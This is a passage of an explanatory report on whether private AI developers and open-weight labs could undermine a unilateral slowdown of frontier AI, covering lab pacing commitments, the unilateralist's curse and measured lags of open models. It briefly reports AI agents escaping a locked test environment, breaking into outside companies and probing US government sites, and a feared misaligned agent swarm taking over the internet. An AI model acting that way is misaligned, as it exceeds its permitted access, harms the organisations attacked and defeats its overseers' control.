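# Could private developers undermine a unilateral AI slowdown?

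## What is a unilateral AI slowdown, and who are the private laggards?

A unilateral AI slowdown is a decision by one AI company, group of companies or country to build more capable AI models more slowly than it could, without the agreement of outside developers. People who favour one mostly want time to test models, guard them against theft, and work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its makers and users intend. The usual objection is that a rival, usually China, would use that time to catch up.

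Private developers might do the same. A few leading labs, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the frontier models, meaning the most capable in existence at a given time, released or not. Other companies in the United States and abroad are behind them, followed, perhaps, by anyone with enough money or enough willing helpers to train a model. A private laggard is a non-state developer that is behind the frontier and takes no part in a slowdown.

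### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, a program has the model predict each next fragment of text ("token") across trillions of tokens, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it useful by showing it worked examples and, increasingly, by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many coding or mathematics problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer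 by themselves, get much of their skill from post-training.

Both stages consume training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modern AI chip has a peak speed of around 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in practice, so one chip would need almost 500 years. Ten thousand chips working together would need two and a half weeks. Frontier runs are larger, and the chips also need buildings, electricity and very fast connections to one another. These requirements are the main reason so few companies are at the frontier.

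Labs also use a great deal of compute for experiments that never become products and for running their existing models as research assistants. A company can therefore get better at building models even while it delays a pretraining run.

The leading labs keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its publisher cannot take it back. Even when a model is closed, customers see its outputs, and another developer can train a model on them. This technique, called distillation, is one way followers keep up.

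### Pausing, pacing and slowing alone

A pause stops the development of more capable models entirely, while pacing lets it continue below the maximum speed. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has likewise said that it does not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, defines pacing more exactly in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction.

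Others want more than pacing. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and scientific consensus that it is safe. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international deal.

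For a laggard the difference is one of arithmetic. Suppose the leaders are eight months ahead and a follower keeps up its normal speed. If the leaders pause, the follower draws level in eight months. If they drop to half speed, it takes sixteen. (Both figures assume that the follower loses no speed of its own once the leaders slow, which is a large assumption.)

Holding back a release is different from slowing development. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public for four months. This leaves the frontier unchanged, since the model exists, but it deprives followers of outputs to learn from.

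A slowdown can also be wider or narrower, and its width decides who is left outside.

A single company can slow down by itself. OpenAI has halted training twice, in July 2026 and again in late September, the second time after its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). If a single lab stops for long, though, its nearest competitors, which are other leading labs rather than laggards, would take the lead.

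A group of companies could slow down together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Competition law is an obstacle, and Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

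Finally, one country could legally require all the developers on its soil to slow down. The United States is the obvious candidate, because the leading labs are there, but President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

### What the labs have proposed and done

Calls to slow AI go back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

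The events of summer 2026 changed minds inside the labs. The chronology in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* begins with Anthropic's Mythos disclosures in April. On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to openly ask for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

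A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading labs published a short open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison's (2026) *Open letters about AI development* reported 1,324 on August 2. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They also did not ask for any change of speed at the time.

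The signatories also said they wanted governments involved because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing no matter what the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slow down.

The companies missing from the letter may matter more for identifying laggards than the total number of signatures. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count from the first evening of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI, and 199 from Google and its DeepMind unit. Meta also had a substantial number. Mowshowitz saw SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, as the one conspicuous absence.

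In a letter released four days before the pacing letter, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, promoted the value of open-weight models and defended distillation as a normal technique. Microsoft organised the letter. OpenAI signed later, so it has endorsed both tools for slowing the frontier and two practices that help followers stay near it. Anthropic did not sign. According to Willison, it said it had never advocated a ban on open weights but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

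In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter and argued that the labs should slow down now. His first reason was that AI had become good enough at building AI to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, which suggested to him that within six to twelve months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

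Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on November 30. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", set out principles for legislation, and described measures Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. Two of those measures are slowdowns in the strict sense.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would extend it if safety progress by January fell short. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because the leading US labs are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to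 twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

The other measure is to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. This is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next, but it doesn't stop the loop, because Anthropic's researchers can still use older models. Anthropic calls this an experiment. Amodei would like governments to require a longer wait of every lab, perhaps starting at 60 to 90 days.

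Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. OpenAI announced a similar delay to its next flagship model the same day (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*).

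Two attempts to model the 14-day wait, one by Lifland and one by Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, both estimate its effect at a matter of weeks. It is hard to tell from outside how much the pretraining delay slowed Anthropic. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have switched its chips to post-training anyway. Another replied that faking a delay announced so publicly would invite a whistleblower. That seems a fair point, but it is an argument about incentives, and nobody has yet offered proof either way.

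The sharper dispute is over whether a lab should stop unilaterally. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes slowing from 90 to 50 km/h. After the second essay, he changed the proposed speed from 50 to 85 km/h. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. This position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and commentators debated it at length in November.

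RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, defended Anthropic with illustrative numbers. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and only 60% when someone else does, then leaving the work to someone else makes a good outcome less likely. This argument assumes that someone else would build it, which is clearly true when only one lab stops. If all the leading labs slow together, that someone else would be a foreign state or a private laggard.

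### Four kinds of private laggard

The nearest private laggards are rival domestic companies, including SpaceX's xAI, Meta, and younger firms such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. Prominent scientists at the last three signed the pacing letter, but their signatures do not bind their employers. These companies have investors, staff and data centres, and they could ignore a voluntary deal among the leaders, though a national law would cover them.

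Even a national law would not cover private companies abroad. Many of the best known are Chinese, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and several publish their models' weights. Another, Mistral, is French. These companies vary in how independent they are of their own governments.

A wealthy individual could in principle buy or rent chips and hire a team. Anyone who did this on a large scale would end up owning something very like a rival company. The motive would differ, though, because a person spending a private fortune needs no customers or investors and could operate at a loss until the money ran out.

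Volunteer networks and small groups have the least money and are the hardest to find. A network might pool its members' computers over the internet to train a model from scratch. A small group might skip pretraining by downloading an open-weight model and improving it.

Publishing weights is best thought of as something any of the four kinds might do, and it makes the weaker kinds stronger. When a company in Hangzhou or California publishes its weights, a group of ten people gets a starting point it could never have paid for.

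### The undermining argument

The claim that private laggards would undermine a unilateral slowdown rests on four premises:

1. Private laggards are close behind the frontier.
2. They can afford to continue.
3. They can advance without the leaders.
4. No available rule would stop them.

If all four hold, a slowdown changes who builds the next dangerous model and does little to change when.

"Close" in the first premise has to mean close relative to the time a slowdown is meant to provide. If a follower reached a capability six months after the frontier did, that lag would be too short for a slowdown meant to provide two years, but more than enough for one meant to provide six weeks.

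The second premise concerns two costs that can move in opposite directions. Keeping up with leaders who continue to advance may get more expensive every year, while reaching a fixed level of capability gets cheaper through algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that reduce the compute required. A pause holds the frontier at a fixed level, so reaching it gets cheaper over time.

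The third is about how much of the laggards' speed comes from the leaders. Laggards distil the leaders' models, read their papers and hire their staff. Much of that would continue under pacing, because the leaders would still be producing new work to copy. Under a long pause it would eventually stop, and the laggards would have to find the next improvements themselves.

The fourth depends largely on the kind of slowdown. A voluntary slowdown doesn't bind anyone outside it, but a government that slows its own labs can also write rules for other companies, chips and cloud providers.

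The premises also have to be true of the same developer, or at least of developers who help one another. It is not enough for one laggard to have the money and an unrelated one to be out of reach of the law. The sections below test each premise in turn, starting with how a private laggard differs from a rival state.

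## How do private laggards differ from a rival state?

Every company is subject to some government's law, so a government can order a company at home to slow down and punish it for refusing. It has to bargain with a rival state or threaten it, because a state makes its own law and no outside court can order it to stop training a model. Companies abroad fall in between, because only their own government can order them to stop. Other governments can ban their products or sanction them, but as Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out, neither step limits what their already published models can do.

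Bargaining between states is hard partly because states care about rank. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. A company, by contrast, can be profitable in second place. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that Chinese start-ups publish their weights because the attention helps them find investors and staff, and because they have too few chips to easily serve users while also training the next model. Neither reason requires them to overtake a competitor. DeepSeek is one exception. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had no interest in anything except making AI models more intelligent, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark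 funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

States can also concentrate resources in ways companies can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total compute matters less than whether it can centralise enough for one domestic lab to match the Americans. A government could order several companies to hand their chips to a single project. DeepSeek can spend only what it earns or raises, and its first outside funding round, in June 2026, brought in around 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion).

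Few states could attempt a frontier project, but many private organisations could. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that more than a dozen organisations in China alone, including start-ups, large technology companies and a non-profit laboratory, were releasing powerful open models.

Restricting the supply of chips can slow both states and companies, though imperfectly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because smugglers get around them. Unlike a start-up or a volunteer network, though, a state can also respond to a chip embargo by building its own chip industry.

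Deterrence works mostly between states. A state has an economy and a population to protect, and it can retaliate. A company can't retaliate the way a state can, so a government has less to fear from confronting one. But the government has to know whom to confront, which is easy with Meta and much harder with a few hundred volunteers in ten countries.

The rival state may even want to help restrain private developers, for the sake of its own security. In Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry warned that AI that writes malicious code could endanger both national security and humanity's common security if non-state actors obtained it.

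### Forethought's compute argument

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, Forethought, 2026) argues that the United States can slow AI development despite competition from China because its main advantage is in compute. The US research lead is only a few months, and China could erase much of it by distilling American models or stealing their weights, but the compute lead is about nine to one and would take years to close. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the compute ratio at roughly ten to one, and Dan Wang's *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, puts it at about seven to one.

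The argument assumes that more compute speeds up research as AI systems do more of the work. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't split perfectly into parallel pieces, so when the two labs' models are equally capable, the US lab's research is only about 1.9 times as fast (close to the square root of 3.5). The US lab could therefore match its Chinese rival's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security.

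Compute also determines how many AI systems a country can run. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States nine, and each spends half a unit on research. China then has half a unit left for running AI systems and the United States has eight and a half, which is 17 times as much. Parrack thinks this would let the United States run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

The part of this argument about research speed applies even more strongly to private followers, because it already compares one company with another. If the square-root pattern held for larger gaps, a leading lab with ten times a follower's compute would do research about three times as fast. But this assumes that both developers' models are equally good. A follower that is still behind can copy discoveries instead of making them, which takes much less compute.

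The nine-to-one US advantage over China in chips doesn't help against domestic laggards, because the US total includes the chips owned by Meta and xAI. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind slowed down and xAI did not, the slowdown could fail even though the United States kept its whole advantage over China.

People also fear different things from a rival state and a private laggard. Parrack considers the risk of losing a national lead, and having more AI than the rival is a sensible response to that. The main fear about a private laggard is that it will build a system it can't control, or publish one that anyone can misuse. More chips would help defend against such a system, but they wouldn't prevent anyone from building it, and the defenders' own models would have been held back by the slowdown.

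A reserve of compute is only useful if the leaders notice in time that they need it. They would probably notice a company that sells its models to the public, but a privately funded project that released nothing could get closer to them before anyone reacted.

### The unilateralist's curse

When a slowdown faces many private developers instead of a single rival state, its success depends on what the least cautious capable developer does.

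*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is about groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

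In their model, each of *n* actors estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the action is in fact harmful, an actor goes ahead only by misjudging it, with some probability *p*. When the errors are independent, the chance that everyone refrains is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

probability that at least one proceeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

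With *p* = 0.1, this probability is 41% for five actors and 99.5% for fifty. The most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, even though nobody in the model is reckless or biased and the average estimate is about right.

Bostrom and colleagues show that the same problem arises when one member of a group can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. A slowdown that works only if every capable developer joins is one example. The risk also grows over time. If five developers each reconsider once a year, with an independent 10% chance of going ahead each time, the chance that at least one goes ahead within three years is 79%.

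These numbers depend on assumptions that fit AI developers unevenly.

The model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but companies also want revenue. Sharing evidence might change the mind of a developer that sincerely believes its next AI model is safe, but it won't dissuade one that understands the risk and wants the money anyway. The revenue motive also makes a 10% chance of continuing look far too low for some developers. Moonshot and xAI are already building stronger AI models, and without a law or a chip shortage, the probability that they continue is close to one. The curse adds little in their case, because one determined developer is enough to undermine a slowdown.

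Among the weakest laggards, plenty of volunteers would try to build a frontier model, but it is unclear whether any would succeed, so *p* has to mean the chance that a group both tries and succeeds. If fifty groups each have an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. But their chances probably aren't independent, because if training a frontier model over home internet connections is impossible for one group, it is likely to be impossible for the others.

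Decisions to proceed are also correlated, since developers read the same papers and see the same accidents. Suppose the evidence of danger is equally likely to turn out strong or weak, and each developer has a 2% chance of proceeding if it is strong and an 18% chance if it is weak. Each developer's overall chance of proceeding is still 10%, but the chance that at least one proceeds falls from 41% to 36% for five developers, and from 99.5% to 82% for fifty. This much correlation lowers the risk, but a slowdown that needs all fifty developers to hold back would still probably fail.

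Developers can also learn from one another's restraint. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers actors who, unlike the naive actors in the original model, treat what others do as evidence. A laggard that saw three better-informed labs stop might conclude that they had seen something worrying, or equally that they had left a market open. Competition makes the second conclusion more likely, and a developer that expects someone else to go ahead has less reason to hold back.

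High costs reduce the unilateralist's curse more than good judgement does, because the curse depends on how many actors can afford to proceed. If fifty organisations want to train a frontier model but only five can pay for it, the relevant number is five. That number rises when costs fall or somebody publishes the weights of a strong model.

A shared law replaces many decisions with one. If a single government has a 10% chance of letting five companies proceed and can enforce its decision, the chance that any of them proceeds is at most 10%, compared with 41% if each company decides independently with a 10% chance of proceeding. Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to laws and other institutions for this reason, but they warn that national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries, since the country that views the action most favorably is the most likely to allow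 it. If three governments decide independently, each with a 10% chance of permitting development, the chance that at least one permits it is 27%.

A voluntary agreement can sometimes have the same effect. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975. That is an encouraging precedent for a pause of several months among people who know one another, although nobody was selling recombinant DNA products at the time.

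### Private companies in a rival state

Whether a dozen Chinese developers count as a dozen actors or as one depends on how far their government controls them. DeepSeek and Moonshot are hard to classify because the evidence supports either reading.

On the first reading, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies. Griessel (2026) recounts in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* that Liang launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Jiang reports that Liang personally put about 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek's June 2026 funding round, the largest share, and kept control of the company's direction. There had been speculation that a state investment fund for the chip industry would lead the round. Moonshot was valued at $30 billion by June 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support has contributed substantially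 to the success of Chinese open models but is not its only cause.

The authorities also police these companies like any others. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator opened an investigation after Anthropic alleged that the two companies had routed sensitive user data to its Claude models. This is modest evidence that the companies are independent of the state, since governments investigate their own agencies too.

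On the second reading, these companies are instruments of state policy or could quickly become so. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's October funding round. In July, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 treat the chips available to Chinese AI firms as the Communist Party's access to compute. Anthropic has an interest in describing the firms this way, because it competes with them and has argued for tighter export controls.

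The strongest evidence for state control is China's new export controls on AI. The government proposed the rules in October and required companies to register covered technologies before exporting them. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, cites a report from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster that both companies had registered and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad. The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, those with more than two trillion parameters, and those among the world's ten most capable. But the commerce ministry promised nearly automatic licences for open-source releases, so for now the government is allowing these exports even though it has a system for restricting them.

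Webster thinks the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks. But being able to block a company's releases is different from directing the company. A company is an arm of the state if officials would make it continue when its owners wanted to stop. If officials merely allow what the owners already want to do, the company is still private, and its own finances and motives are the best guide to what it will do next.

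DeepSeek and Moonshot look private by that test today, although no outsider has seen it applied. Signs of a change would include Beijing pooling several companies' chips in one laboratory, choosing their research goals, or ordering them to reserve their best models for government use. DeepSeek's new state-backed shareholders make such a change easier, but they don't prove that it has happened.

Beijing's veto still matters a great deal for a slowdown. If Beijing used it, it could replace a dozen companies' separate decisions with its own, and American diplomats would have a single government to persuade. As long as Beijing lets the companies proceed, each decides for itself, and the most eager one sets the pace.

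## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

The first premise of the undermining argument is that private laggards are close behind the frontier. This is easiest to check for developers that publish their weights, because anyone can download and test their models. To measure a lag, a researcher scores an open-weight model on a test, finds when a closed model first reached that score, and calculates how much later the open-weight model did.

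*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Progress Index, a combined score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On November 4, 2026, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level at the start of September, so Kimi was 64 days behind when it was released.

By December 3 nobody had published a stronger open-weight model, and the same lag had grown to 93 days. A lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops, so a figure from release day is the lowest in each cycle. If a new open leader appears every three months, the average over all days is about six weeks higher than the release-day figure. Some of the disagreement among published estimates comes only from this difference in how the lag is measured.

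Release-day lags also vary a lot between models. Raschka gives lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in summer 2026, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026. Ergo is the best American open-weight model, so the American leader is about three months behind the Chinese one.

### Epoch's three months and four months

The most widely quoted estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A single benchmark stops being useful for comparing models after a year or two, when all the good ones score close to 100%. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scores in the low 120s on this scale, and the best models of spring 2026 score almost 160.

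For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch measured how much later the best open model reached each capability score than the best closed model. The lag averaged 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025 (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months), which Epoch's headline rounds to three. There was no gap for a while in 2024, because Llama 3.1 405B matched the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

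In May 2026 Epoch AI changed how it measured the gap. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months.

The estimate depends heavily on the words "not significantly better." ECI scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. Epoch used a generous rule, counting the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 153.5. On those central estimates, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. But the plausible ranges of the two scores overlap heavily, so Kimi can count as matching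 Gemini or a newer model under a rule that accepts statistical ties. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind. Epoch measured a different period with a different procedure, and four months is well within the earlier confidence interval.

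### One model, several lags

The disagreement is clearest when several groups test the same model. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and at least four groups compared it with older closed models.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by the GitHub user yaroslavvb, uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a different composite from the Progress Index. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests in mathematics, science, software and cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), concentrates on cyberattacks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, averages four benchmarks for agents.

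| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Agent benchmarks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

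The longest lag is about twice the shortest, for the same weights on the same day.

Part of the difference comes from the length of the tasks. UK AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as closed models from four months earlier. The simulated attack has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI treats the attack result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks and can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The longer lag still deserves some weight, since people who want a slowdown worry most about long autonomous work.

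### Training towards public tests

Developers can train on public benchmark questions by accident, if the questions turn up in text collected from the web, or build practice exercises that closely resemble them. Epoch thinks open-weight developers do more of this than the leading labs, and gives it as one reason why its four-month estimate of the gap is probably too low.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how large the effect can be. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%, a gap of 6 points. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished benchmark, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a gap of 36 points. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus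 4.6, which is older than both.

(The two tests also differ in difficulty, and an easy test squeezes everyone together at the top. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. Anybody who looked only at that result would conclude that there was no lag.)

An analysis of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026 estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so, using about 110 crossings in total.

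There are a few reasons to be careful with the eight-to-ten figure. Some of the "private" tests are only partly private. OpenAI had access to material from one of them, which could have inflated closed models' scores. The owners of private tests also often run open models through outside hosting companies, to keep the questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. Bad hosting doesn't explain the PortBench result, though, because CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran them on its own servers, and checked the set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two other tests.

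Private tests probably come closer to real use, because benchmarks seldom include a customer's actual problem. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their composite score, but that they still preferred Fable for their daily tasks, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it.

The gap also varies by subject. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on the Progress Index, but it did far worse than the best American models in a joint British and American test of cyberattack ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Most other estimates put open models around six months behind in cyber skills. Lyptus Research compared models by how long the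 hacking tasks they can complete would take a human, and found open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026 Epoch calculated a version of the ECI from cyber tests alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the top open model, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier.

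Longer lags also appear in areas unrelated to hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of whether models can reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### Months behind and points behind

All of these figures measure how long open-weight models take to match earlier frontier models, not the current gap in capability. When GLM-5.2 came out, it scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

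If the frontier rose at a steady speed, the two measures would carry the same information, because

lag in months = distance in points ÷ points the frontier gains per month.

The frontier doesn't rise steadily. When the leading models suddenly improve, open-weight models immediately fall further behind in points, but their lag in months barely changes because they still match the same older model as they did the week before. The lag grows only later, if open-weight models take a long time to match the improvement.

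In Epoch's May estimate, the average gap was 8 ECI points, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart. Converting the points into time that way gives a lag of more than eight months, about twice Epoch's own figure. The generous rule about ties accounts for some of the difference, and uneven progress at the frontier probably accounts for the rest.

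The lag that matters for a slowdown is how long followers will take to reach today's frontier, which no one can measure in advance. The available estimates measure past lags, and using them as a forecast assumes that the next advances will be about as hard to copy as the last ones.

That assumption was tested in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2's four-month lag was measured against models from before the jump, and UK AISI warned that the lag did not predict whether open models would make a similar one. In one CAISI test, models try to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

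By late September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, similarly capable open models had arrived, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and "similarly capable" is a looser standard than an equal score. But Barry's estimate for the same model, six to seven months, is not very different. Anthropic had also kept Mythos Preview from the general public, so restricting access did not prevent other developers from reaching roughly the same ability within half a year.

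### Is the lag growing?

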